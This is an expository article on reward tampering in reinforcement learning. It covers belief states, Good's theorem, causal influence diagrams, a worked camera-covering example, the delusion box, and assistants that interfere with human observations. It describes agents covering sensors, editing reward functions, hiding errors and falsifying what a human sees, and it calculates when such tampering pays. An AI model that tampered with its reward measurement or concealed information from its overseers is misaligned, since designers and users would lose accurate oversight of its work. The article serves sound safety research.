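# Whether reinforcement learning agents prefer to manipulate the observations that determine their reward

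## What an agent sees, believes and is rewarded for

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it a high numerical score, called the reward. Everything the agent interacts with is called the environment. In practice, the reward depends on a measurement, made for example by a camera with software that interprets the picture, a satellite navigation receiver, or a person who gives marks. The agent can often affect how the measurement is made as well as the thing being measured. A cleaning robot, for example, might earn its reward by removing dirt or by blocking the sensor that detects dirt. Researchers have developed a small body of theory and run some more recent experiments on when an agent does better by blocking the sensor and when it does better by keeping the sensor accurate.

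An optimal agent takes the course of action with the highest expected reward, so here it "prefers" tampering exactly when tampering has a higher expected reward than the alternatives. A trained agent learns from limited experience and may never discover that tampering would earn it more reward. Most of the theory concerns optimal agents, and a proof about them does not establish what a particular trained system will do.

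### The loop and its boundary

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook (2018), describes how an agent interacts with its environment in a series of time steps. At each step the agent receives a description of the environment's state and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is always a single number, and finds itself in a new state. The agent aims to maximise the *return*, the sum of all future rewards. Where the interaction has no natural end, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 keeps the sum finite by giving distant rewards less weight.

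A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, describes the loop mathematically. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a). "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the current state and action, the earlier history doesn't help predict what comes next. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return.

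Sutton and Barto draw the boundary between agent and environment at what the agent can change at will. A robot's motors and sensing hardware therefore belong to its environment, even though they are inside its body. The calculation of reward belongs there too, because it defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's "ability to change arbitrarily". This is easier to accept for a chess program than for a robot with an arm and a camera, because the camera is part of the environment, which the robot's actions affect.

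### Hidden facts and belief states

An agent in an MDP sees the state perfectly, which few real agents can do. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot in an office building to which a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. The robot can be nearly sure that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, but not know which. The paper models such cases as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, which adds to an MDP a set of possible observations and an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. A hidden variable is any fact that matters to the outcome and that the agent cannot observe directly.

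The observation function depends on the action a, so an action can change what the agent sees without changing anything else. Wiping a lens and covering one are both examples. The POMDP has no separate categories for actions that gather information and actions that spoil it.

Since the agent cannot act on the state, it acts on a *belief state*: a probability for each state the world might be in, given everything the agent has seen and done. Kaelbling and colleagues show that this is all the memory it needs. With a correctly computed belief state in hand, no further detail of the past would help it to earn more. After each action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one:

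b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, before the agent accounts for the observation. Multiplying by O(s′, a, o) gives more weight to states that make the observation likely and less to the others, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The best-known illustration in the same paper has a tiger behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. The agent receives a reward of 10 for opening the prize door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening. When it listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. Suppose the agent starts out thinking the two doors equally likely to hide the tiger, listens once and hears the tiger on the left. It now believes "left" with probability 0.85. It listens again and hears the tiger on the left again. Listening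 does not move the tiger, so the sum in the formula equals the old belief. The weight for "left" is 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 and the weight for "right" is 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. Dividing the weight for "left" by their total, 0.745, gives a new belief in "left" of about 0.97.

The example also shows why the agent should keep the whole distribution and not just its best guess. The best guess is "left" after one growl and after two, but the expected reward for opening the right-hand door is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 after one growl and about +6.7 after two.

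An agent that plans with beliefs needs a reward for each belief state. This reward is the average of R(s, a) over the states, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. Kaelbling and colleagues found this odd, because the agent seems to earn reward merely for believing that it is in good states. They reply that the belief comes from a correct model of the world and the sensors, so it matches the true frequencies and the average is the true expected reward. The reply is sound, but it depends on the model being correct.

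### Intended and observed reward

In the tiger problem, the reward depends on where the tiger is, regardless of what the agent has heard. Designers of real systems seldom have access to the true state either, so they have to compute the reward from a measurement. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) includes this difference in the POMDP. The agent receives an implemented reward, which is a function of the observation alone, and never receives the intended reward, which is the function of the true state that the designer cares about. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls these the *observed reward* and the *intended reward*.

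*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a toy world in which the reward an agent observes can differ from how well it does its task. The agent walks around a small garden and waters tomato plants by stepping on them. At every step, each tomato has a 3% chance of drying out. The observed reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered, while a second score, hidden from the agent, counts the tomatoes that are watered. One square contains a bucket. When the agent steps there, the bucket goes over its head and every tomato looks watered. If it stays there, it gets the maximum observed reward while the plants dry out.

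Leike and colleagues admit that the test may look unfair. An agent guided only by the reward cannot tell the bucket from a clever solution such as turning on a sprinkler, because both make all the tomatoes look wet.

### Tampering and gaming

Two steps connect the state of the world to the observed reward. The first turns the state into an observation, and the second, the reward function, turns the observation into a number. An agent can interfere with either step, or it can leave both alone and exploit a badly chosen reward function.

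*Observation tampering* interferes with the link between the world and the agent's observations. Everitt and colleagues, who call it RF-input tampering ("RF" for reward function), imagine a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug makes the car appear to be at its destination, so the car stops driving. The reward function works as designed, but it receives a false position. The extreme case in the literature is the delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent rewrite all its observations before they reach it.

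In *reward function tampering*, the agent changes the rule that turns observations into reward, even though the observations themselves may be accurate. The rule is typically a program on a nearby machine, and an agent with access to that machine could edit the program so that it always returns the maximum reward. Everitt and colleagues also imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and learns to write its own. Language models have edited their reward functions under artificial conditions. According to the review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks in 2024, and the models then rewrote their own reward functions in under 1% of held-out trials, without having been trained to do so.

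An agent can game its reward without interfering with its observations or the calculation of its reward. Leike and colleagues built a boat race, modelled on the video game CoastRunners, in which the agent earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. The designer wants the boat to complete laps, but it can collect just as many points by moving back and forth over a single arrow tile. The boat's position is observed correctly and its points are added up correctly, so the problem is what the designer chose to reward.

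It is not always clear what counts as observation tampering. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera sees, but nobody would call that tampering. Everitt and colleagues therefore count a change as tampering only if it takes the relation between world and observation outside the range the designer intended, so the classification depends on the designer's intentions as well as on the physics. They add that the relation has to run from the *task-relevant* facts to the observation. If an agent holds a photograph up to the lens, the camera still works normally, but the picture no longer depends on the diamonds, dirt or tomatoes it was supposed to show. They treat observation tampering as one kind of gaming, in which the agent fools the reward function through its input. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) instead divides cases into flawed reward signals and environments with too few constraints,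 and acknowledges that the boundary between them is fuzzy.

Papers use the term *wireheading* inconsistently. It comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively. Everitt and colleagues mention it as a name for tampering with the reward program or its output. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) uses it, along with "reward tampering", for any direct manipulation of reward channels, and reserves "reward hacking" for the exploitation of misspecified objectives. Africa and Ting treat wireheading as the subset of reward hacking in which the agent manipulates the measurement. A claim that an agent "wireheads" can therefore mean that it edited its reward function or that it covered a camera, and locking the reward program would prevent only the former.

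### How to read a causal influence diagram

Much of the theory uses *causal influence diagrams*. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) introduces them with the example of a program that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. A square stands for the agent's decision, here the recommendation. A diamond or octagon stands for what the agent is trying to maximise, here fitness. Circles stand for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can causally affect another, and a dotted arrow into a square means that the agent knows the value when it decides. The best recommendation depends on how active the user is. The program cannot see this, but it can see the step count on a fitness tracker, so a dotted arrow runs from the step count to the decision.

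Such a program could gain from a change to some part of the diagram in two ways. More physical activity would raise fitness directly, while a more accurate step count would help only by improving the program's recommendation. Inflating the step count would gain the program nothing, because the count affects fitness only through the program's own decision.

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) turned this way of reading diagrams into a theorem for those with one decision. The agent can have an incentive to control X as a means to reward only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to the reward. For the GPS car, one chain runs from driving to the car's position, then to the GPS reading, then to the reward. Another runs from exploiting the bug straight to the GPS reading, then to the reward. If the reward could instead depend on the car's true position,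 no arrow would lead directly from the reading to the reward. The reading would matter only as a guide to later steering, and the car could gain by influencing it only if that made the reading more informative.

If no chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the reward, X cannot carry any effect from one to the other, which rules the incentive out whatever the numbers are. A chain that is present proves much less, because an arrow means only that one thing *may* depend on another, and the dependence can be nil. The GPS bug, for example, might shift the reading by a metre in a random direction, which would not help the car arrive. This is why Everitt and colleagues say that a graph "admits" an incentive, meaning that some set of numbers consistent with the arrows would produce one. The graph also cannot rank incentives by strength. If a car can earn reward both by driving and by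 exploiting a bug, which one earns more reward depends on the probabilities, rewards and penalties, which the graph does not show. Finally, a proof that there is no incentive holds only if the graph is correct. A designer who does not know about the bug will leave out its arrow, and the graph will then look safe.

### Two drawers and a camera

A graph cannot show whether tampering yields more reward, so consider an example small enough to calculate. A diamond lies in one of two drawers, the left with probability p and the right with probability 1 − p. The agent knows p but cannot observe which drawer holds the diamond. It will open one drawer and put whatever it finds on a tray, and a camera over the tray reports whether it has retrieved a diamond.

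Before it opens a drawer, the agent may scan once, which reduces its reward by 0.1 and indicates the correct drawer with probability 0.9. If the scan indicates left, the agent's belief in "left" changes by Bayes' rule from p to 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)). This is 0.9 for p = 0.5 and about 0.79 for p = 0.3.

Instead of scanning, the agent may take a penalty of 0.1 to tape a picture of a diamond over the camera, which then shows a diamond whatever is on the tray. This option comes from a gridworld by Everitt and colleagues, where the agent can cover parts of its view with fake diamonds. The agent may also do neither and open a drawer based on p alone. An uncovered camera is always accurate, the agent has no other view of the tray, and it knows whether it has taped up the picture.

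The intended reward is 1 for a retrieved diamond and 0 otherwise. Three rewards that the agent might actually receive are to be compared, each less whatever the agent has spent on a scan or a picture:

| Reward | What it depends on | Amount before costs |
|---|---|---|
| State-based | What is really on the tray, whether or not anyone observes it | 1 for a diamond, 0 otherwise |
| Sensor-based | The camera's current picture | 1 if it shows a diamond, 0 otherwise |
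| Belief-based | The agent's belief state after the camera reading | The probability it gives to a diamond on the tray |

When the lens is clear, all three amounts are equal, because the camera shows what is on the tray and the agent has no reason to doubt the image. They can differ only when the picture covers the lens.

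## When an agent wants accurate observations

In the two-drawer example, the state-based reward depends only on what is on the tray, whatever the agent does to the camera. Observations can help the agent only by helping it choose the right drawer.

If the agent chooses a drawer using p alone, it opens the likelier one and succeeds with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. If it scans and opens the drawer that the scan indicates, it succeeds with probability 0.9 wherever the diamond is. Scanning reduces its reward by 0.1, so its expected reward is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and scanning is better when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. Taping up the picture also reduces its reward by 0.1 but still leaves it to choose a drawer using p alone, so the agent never covers the camera.

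| p | Open on p alone | Scan first | Cover the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.8** | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | **0.8** | 0.6 |
| 0.15 | **0.85** | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | **0.95** | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The value of information is the rise in expected reward from seeing a signal before acting, before subtracting the signal's cost. For the scan, it is 0.4 at p = 0.5, 0.2 at p = 0.3, and 0.05 at p = 0.15, where it is less than the cost. At p = 0.05 it is zero, because the scan cannot change the agent's choice. A scan that indicates "left" raises the agent's belief in "left" from 0.05 to about 0.32, but the agent still opens the right-hand drawer.

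The camera's picture doesn't help this agent for the same reason, because it arrives after the last choice. If using the tape carried no penalty, the agent would be indifferent between covering the lens and leaving it clear. It would prefer a clear lens if the picture could inform a later choice. Suppose that p is 0.5 and the agent may also open the second drawer, for a penalty of 0.2. With a clear lens, it opens one drawer, looks at the picture and opens the other only if the tray is empty, which gives it 0.9 on average. With a covered lens, its best option is to open both drawers every time, which gives it 0.8. Covering the lens would therefore leave it 0.1 worse off on average, even if using the tape carried no penalty.

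### Why free information cannot hurt

The general result is usually named after the statistician I. J. Good, who published a three-page proof in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces its history. Good was answering a question that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years before: why should someone placing a bet prefer a probability based on more evidence, if one based on little evidence is correct relative to that evidence? Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note in the 1920s, Janina Hosiasson had published related arguments in 1931, and Leonard Savage had included a proof in his 1954 book on statistics.

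Suppose an agent must choose an act a. It assigns a probability P(h) to each hypothesis h about the world, and act a has utility u(a, h) if h is true. Before it acts, it can see a free signal with possible results e. The expected utilities of deciding at once and of deciding after the signal are:

Now: maxₐ Σₕ P(h) u(a, h)

After: Σₑ maxₐ Σₕ P(h) P(e | h) u(a, h)

Looking at the signal before acting gives at least as much expected utility as deciding at once. To prove this, let a₀ be the best act without the signal. An agent that looked at the signal and took a₀ regardless would get the same expected utility as deciding at once, because the probabilities P(e | h) add up to 1 over all the results. For each result, the best act given that result does at least as well as a₀, so adding up over the results gives the inequality. The two expected utilities are equal only if some single act is best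 whatever the signal turns out to be.

The probabilities for the scan at p = 0.3 make the proof visible:

| | Diamond on the left | Diamond on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Scan indicates left | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Scan indicates right | 0.03 | 0.63 |

An agent that decides at once has to pick one column, and the better column adds up to 0.70. If it scans first, it can pick the larger number in each row, for a total of 0.27 + 0.63 = 0.90.

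Good pointed out that looking up one's own records is also an observation, so the proof applies to evidence the agent already has. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) similarly proves that when an agent acts over a series of steps, a choice based on more of its history never has a lower expected value than a choice based on less. The paper describes this as a simple case of David Blackwell's theorem from the early 1950s. By that theorem, if adding noise to one signal can reproduce another, the noisier signal is never more useful, whatever the decision.

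The proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, that it assigns one definite probability to each hypothesis, and that its choice of act is not itself evidence about which hypothesis is true. It also assumes that looking does not itself reduce utility or change the facts or the options. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, shows how this can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure, which uses it up.

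The agent must also be able to ignore the signal. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) gives a case in which free information has a value of −½ because the agent has to act on it. Similarly, if the two-drawer agent started at p = 0.95 and had to open whichever drawer the scan indicated, its chance of success would fall from 0.95 to 0.9. The agent must also be certain that it will update correctly and then choose well. Its utility must depend on what happens, not on what it believes, and nobody else may behave differently because of what the agent has seen.

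### Why the agent cannot plan to fool itself

An agent might still hope to tamper with its observations so as to end up with a more pleasant belief. A Bayesian agent that remembers what it did cannot expect this to work. Averaged over the possible results of any observation, its later belief in a hypothesis equals its present belief:

Σₑ P(e) P(h | e) = Σₑ P(h and e) = P(h)

The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, which gave the rule its popular name, points out that if an agent is fairly sure it will see weak evidence for a hypothesis, it must also assign a small probability to seeing strong evidence against it.

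Suppose p is 0.3 and the agent has opened the right-hand drawer, so it believes with probability 0.7 that a diamond is on the tray. If the lens is clear, this belief will rise to 1 with probability 0.7 and fall to 0 with probability 0.3, for an average of 0.7. If the agent has taped up the picture, the camera will show a diamond whether or not one is on the tray. The agent knows this, so the likelihoods in Bayes' rule are equal and cancel, and the belief stays at 0.7.

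Salow similarly argues in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* that nobody can carry out an "intentionally biased inquiry", such as an investigation of their own popularity that they expect to produce mostly favourable evidence. People who ask only their close friends can expect compliments, but should give them little weight.

The agent can choose how widely its later beliefs will spread around their fixed average. Skyrms uses this to prove Good's theorem a second way, as Ramsey had done. If the agent's belief in "left" is b, its expected reward from opening the likelier drawer is b or 1 − b, whichever is larger. The graph of this reward against b is a V with its lowest point at b = 0.5. At p = 0.3, the scan moves the belief to about 0.79 or about 0.05, where the expected rewards are about 0.79 and 0.95, and their weighted average is 0.9. For any state-based reward, the corresponding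 graph is a V or a bowl, so spreading the belief out can raise the average expected reward but never lower it.

### Influencing an observation to improve it

Causal influence diagrams express the same idea without numbers. Everitt and colleagues conclude that if an observation can affect the reward only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative about something else.

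In the fitness example, the program could gain from a firmware upgrade that made the tracker's step count more accurate. Everitt and colleagues call this an incentive for information and contrast it with an incentive for direct control, such as the incentive to increase the user's physical activity. An agent can have both incentives towards the same variable if that variable is connected to the reward in both ways.

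An agent gains nothing from improving a redundant observation. Suppose the program also sees an estimate of walking distance that other software calculates from the step count alone. The estimate adds no information beyond the step count, so the program can make an optimal recommendation without it and has nothing to gain from making the estimate more accurate. Everitt and colleagues therefore delete the dotted arrows from redundant observations before they look for chains of arrows to the reward.

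Blackwell's comparison explains why an agent never gains by spoiling an observation of this kind. An agent with an accurate reading could always spoil it privately, for instance by tossing a coin to decide whether to swap it for a false one, so it can achieve anything with the accurate reading that it could achieve with the spoiled one. In the two-drawer example, the scan affects the reward only through the choice of drawer. The agent therefore has no reason to jam the scanner, and when it scans, it would give up as much as 0.05 in reward to raise the scanner's accuracy from 0.9 to 0.95.

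"Informative" here means informative to the agent. A camera that showed a diamond exactly when the tray was empty would be as useful as a normal camera to an agent that knew about the reversal, so the agent would have no reason to repair it for a person watching the same screen. The result also fails if the reward depends directly on the reading.

### Agents that doubt or forget

Skyrms gives an example of an agent that cannot rely on its future self. A prisoner expects his captor to put a "mindworm" into his brain, which will make him update on the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. He would do better not to see the result. Neth shows in *Rational Aversion to Information* that a much weaker doubt about future updating can also justify avoiding information. Good's proof requires the agent to be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Neth argues that a rational agent should not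 be certain of this, because it is an empirical matter, and a stroke, for example, could prevent it. An agent with such doubts can be rationally required to refuse free information, even if it would in fact have updated perfectly.

The two-drawer example shows how much an agent must doubt its own reading of a scan before it should refuse to scan. Suppose p is 0.3 and the agent thinks there is a probability q that it will mistake the scan's result for its opposite. If it scans and acts on its resulting belief, it succeeds with probability 0.9(1 − q) + 0.1q = 0.9 − 0.8q. Without a scan, it succeeds with probability 0.7. So it should refuse a scan with no penalty if q is above 0.25, and a scan with the usual penalty of 0.1 if q is above 0.125.

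The possibility matters for proposals that rely on AI systems to value what they can learn from people. In the Off-Switch Game, a model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an AI system lets a human switch it off because it is uncertain about human preferences and can learn about them from the human's decision. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) objects that such a system might not value learning, and that even if it did, it might not learn people's actual preferences.

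Forgetting also makes self-deception possible. If the agent could tape up the picture and then erase its memory of doing so, it would see a diamond, assume the camera was working and become certain of success. Beforehand, it could predict that its belief in success would rise from 0.7 to 1. It would still gain nothing under the state-based reward, because the tray would be no fuller, and it might lose reward if it had further choices to make.

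### Risk, prediction and feelings

The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a decision theory for people who care more about bad outcomes than expected utility allows. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, explain how it conflicts with Good's theorem. Expected utility equals the utility of the worst outcome plus each successive improvement multiplied by the probability of getting at least that much. Buchak first applies a function r to each of those probabilities. With r(x) = x², a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only 0.25, so the worst outcome matters more than in expected utility.

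Campbell-Moore and Salow apply this to a lottery with 100 tickets. One option pays $1,000 whatever the ticket. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 on the rest. If utility equals money, the safe option is worth 1,000 and the risky one is worth 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.1² × 1,000 = 990.1, so the agent prefers the safe one. Suppose someone offers to tell the agent whether its ticket is among the first eleven. If it is, the risky option has a 10 in 11 chance of paying $2,000, which is worth about 1,653, and the agent will switch to it. If it is not, the two options pay the same. Accepting the offer therefore amounts to choosing the risky option, so the agent prefers not to know.

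Buchak's explanation is that relevant evidence may mislead an agent into choosing a worse act than it otherwise would have. The chance of useful evidence always outweighs this danger for an agent that maximises expected utility, but it may not for a risk-avoidant agent.

However, a risk-averse agent is not always averse to information. In the two-drawer example, r(x) = x² makes the agent scan over a wider range of p, from about 0.16 to about 0.84, because there is no safe option and the scan is the best protection against ending up with nothing. Standard reinforcement learning maximises expected return, so the exception does not apply to it. The exception could apply to an agent designed to be cautious by giving extra weight to bad outcomes.

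Another exception is an agent that treats its own choice as evidence about the world. In Newcomb's problem, a person may take an opaque box alone or take it together with a visible $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the person to take only that box. Skyrms adds a free peek into the opaque box, and assumes that the predictor is just as accurate about people offered the peek. A person who follows *evidential decision theory* values an act by what they would expect on learning that they had done it. They refuse to look, because after looking they would take both boxes whatever they saw, and that would be evidence that the opaque box was empty. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that the advice to look before you leap may be false in general, and that the correct advice is to make your act depend on the answer to a question. Looking is rational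 when it is a way of doing this.

Utility can also depend directly on beliefs. The economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy have modelled people whose welfare depends partly on feelings about the future, such as anxiety. People often decline free medical tests whose results could guide their treatment. Suppose a person believes with probability 0.7 that they are healthy, and their peace of mind is the square root of that probability. Without a test, it is about 0.84. A conclusive test would make it 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.7. The person is not deceived in either case, but they prefer not to know because peace of mind, unlike the expected reward from choosing a drawer, falls on average when new information can move the belief up or down. An agent that is rewarded whenever its belief is above some threshold can also prefer not to know.

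### When someone else reacts

Good recognised in a 1974 paper that his argument does not work when one person decides whether another should learn something before choosing. One reason is that the two may want different things. *Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) gives an example in which an uninformed person chooses an act that gives the sender of information a payoff of about 0.71. With full information, that person chooses differently and the sender's payoff falls to 0.

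Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, show that an agent may have a reason to restrict what a person sees even when the two want the same thing. In their model, a human and an AI assistant receive the same reward, but only the human knows how it depends on what happens, and each may see only part of the world. An action by the assistant is *observation-interfering* if some other action would have the same effect on the world and on the immediate reward but would give the human a more informative observation, in Blackwell's sense. Because the effects must be the same, the definition excludes cases in which the assistant reduces the human's information in exchange for another benefit. For example, taping over a camera that a person was watching would meet the definition if the tape had no other effect on the world or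 the immediate reward.

If the assistant sees nothing that the human does not, it never needs to interfere with the human's observations. Emmons and colleagues give the example of an assistant installing CUDA, software for programming graphics processors, on a machine that keeps no logs. The installation works half the time. The human then chooses whether to run an experiment, which gives a reward of 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Not running it gives 0. Without logs, running the experiment gives an average reward of −0.5, so the human does not run it. If the assistant first turns logging back on, the human can run the experiment only when the installation has worked, and the average reward is 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, which reveals its errors when the installation fails. An assistant trained on the approval of a person who sees only part of what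 happens can instead have an incentive to hide its errors.

This changes when the assistant has private information. Suppose the human asks for a list of the available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the other software. The assistant can't send a message, but it can remove items from the list. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions, so that whatever the human picks will work. If it could tell the human which version to install, it would not need to remove anything, although Emmons and colleagues note that in practice messages take time to read and may be misunderstood.

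An assistant can also have an incentive to falsify what a human sees in order to learn her preferences. Suppose she is choosing between two computers, both built around ordinary processors. She cares a lot about whether a machine has graphics processors and only a little about the brand of its ordinary ones. The assistant will later have to choose a machine for her, so it makes one of the two look like it has graphics processors and watches which she picks. She could reveal her preference without this, such as by picking machine 1 to mean "graphics", but only if she and the assistant had already agreed on that code. If she simply picks the machine she likes better, the assistant does best to falsify what she sees. The incentive disappears if the two can communicate freely in both directions.

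Human error creates a third incentive, even when neither side has private information. One of two command options is worth 0 and the other is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual page shows which option is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that the human makes more mistakes when the options are closer in value, according to a standard formula. With the summary, she compares an average of 4 with 0 and almost always chooses correctly, for an expected reward of about 3.93. With the manual, she compares 1 with 0 half the time and makes more mistakes, so her expected reward is about 3.86. The assistant should therefore withhold the manual.

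Emmons and colleagues reconcile the first of these incentives with Good's theorem by looking at the assistant's whole policy. A shortened list of CUDA versions is less informative than a full one to someone who knows only that items are missing, but more informative to someone who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, because it shows which ones will work. If interference is judged by what the human can infer from the assistant's policy, some optimal pair of policies always avoids it. The proof resembles Good's. If an optimal assistant withholds information, a more informative policy can replace its own, and the human can add the missing noise herself. She then behaves exactly as before, so the pair does no worse.

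This requires a human who knows the assistant's policy and responds to it optimally. Interference makes her less certain, but her probabilities are still right, so Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception". The incentives to learn her preferences and to protect her from mistakes arise because she does not respond optimally, and in those cases the assistant may have to interfere even when its policy is judged as a whole.

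In a simulation, how many products an assistant should hide from a human depends on how much the assistant knows and how randomly she chooses. The human chooses one of five products, each worth the sum of two random attributes. She sees one attribute of each product, and the assistant may see the other. When the assistant has no private information, the average reward falls with every product it hides. The more it knows, the more products it should hide, until hiding another would lose too much of the human's own information. When her choices are almost random, it should hide four of the five and in effect choose for her, even if it can see the second attribute of only two products.

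## Rewards read from a sensor

When the reward depends on the state, an observation helps the agent only by guiding its choices. A sensor-based reward depends on the observation itself, so a false reading can earn more than a true one even if it leads the agent to choose badly. In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) attribute this difference to a single arrow from the observation to the reward in a causal diagram. They argue that this arrow is always present in practice, although models with state-based rewards omit it.

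### Covering the camera

In the two-drawer example, the picture taped over the camera always shows a diamond. Under the sensor-based reward, covering the camera therefore earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, regardless of which drawer holds the diamond or which one the agent opens. The other two options earn the same as under the state-based reward.

| p | Open on p alone | Scan first | Cover the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
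| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | **0.9** |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | **0.9** |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.8 | **0.9** |
| 0.05 | **0.95** | 0.85 | 0.9 |

The agent covers the camera whenever p is between 0.1 and 0.9. Outside that range it leaves the camera uncovered and opens the more likely drawer, which earns an average reward above 0.9. The camera, the picture and the reward rule are the same in every row of the table, so whether the agent tampers depends only on its belief about the hidden variable.

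The agent does better by tampering if the penalty is smaller than the gap between 1 and the highest reward it can get with the camera uncovered. The gap is 0.2 at p = 0.5 and 0.05 at p = 0.05. It is never more than 0.2, so a penalty above 0.2 would deter this agent at every value of p. Even a perfect scanner would raise the reward for scanning only to 0.9, the same as for covering the camera.

Once the picture covers the camera, the agent gets the same reward whichever drawer it opens, so it has no reason to choose the one more likely to hold a diamond. At p = 0.3, an agent that scanned would put a diamond on the tray with probability 0.9. An agent that covers the camera puts one there with probability 0.7 or 0.3, depending on which drawer it opens.

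The nearly certain agent does the task partly because it has to decide about the tape before it opens a drawer. If it could wait for the camera's report and tape up the picture before the reward was calculated, it would open the likelier drawer, then cover the lens if the tray was empty. This would earn 0.95 on average at p = 0.5 and 0.995 at p = 0.05, more than any other option. The agent would tamper only after failures, so a designer who saw only its successes would not see any tampering.

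Repetition also narrows the range of p in which the agent does the task. If someone hides a new diamond each round with the same p, a picture taped over the lens at the start lasts for every round. At p = 0.05, opening the likelier drawer earns 0.95 a round, while the picture earns 1 a round, minus a single penalty of 0.1. The totals are equal after two rounds, and the picture is better from the third. At p = 0.01, it is better from the eleventh. An agent that expects many rounds will therefore leave the lens clear only if it is almost certain to succeed in each one.

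### The delusion box

Unlike the two-drawer agent, which knows that it can cover its camera, the agent in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) has to learn whether it can. Ring and Orseau model it on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate, with more weight on shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

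Ring and Orseau split the world into an inner environment and a delusion box that stands between it and the agent. The agent's action has two parts, a = ⟨d, aₑ⟩. The second part, aₑ, is an ordinary action, to which the inner environment responds with an observation oₑ. The first part, d, is a program that the box runs on this observation before the agent receives it:

o = d(oₑ)

At the start, d leaves every observation unchanged. The agent can replace d at any step, for example with a program that always shows the same picture. Ring and Orseau assume that the inner environment cannot read the program, so nobody there can detect or punish its use.

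A reinforcement learning agent receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as one part of the observation. It can therefore send the box a program that overwrites this number with 1 and leaves the rest alone. Let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and let r be its expected reward per step if the box exists and it does not use it. Ring and Orseau compare the value of the two courses of action:

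With the box: at least P × 1

Without the box: at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1

The first line counts nothing for the case in which no box exists. The second allows the agent the maximum reward in that case. The agent is sure to use the box once the first exceeds the second:

P > 1 − P(1 − r)

P(2 − r) > 1

P > 1/(2 − r)

The agent uses the box once P exceeds about 0.67 if r is 0.5, or about 0.91 if r is 0.9. As in the two-drawer example, an agent that can earn nearly the full reward from the task has little to gain by tampering, so it needs to be more confident that tampering will work.

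The agent will start to use the box by the time P reaches the threshold, but it may start at a much lower P. Suppose the task earns r whether or not a box exists, and the agent loses nothing by sending a program to a box that isn't there. Trying the box then earns P + (1 − P)r, which is more than r for any P above zero. If a failed attempt instead forfeits the whole reward, trying the box is better when P is greater than r, which is still below Ring and Orseau's threshold. At r = 0.5, for example, the agent would start when P passes 0.5 rather than 0.67.

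Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, objects that these arguments "are not complete proofs though they are written formally". He replaces "more than" and "less than" in Ring and Orseau's bounds with "at least" and "at most", which leaves the threshold unchanged. He also points out that the argument does not depend on how AIXI assigns probabilities.

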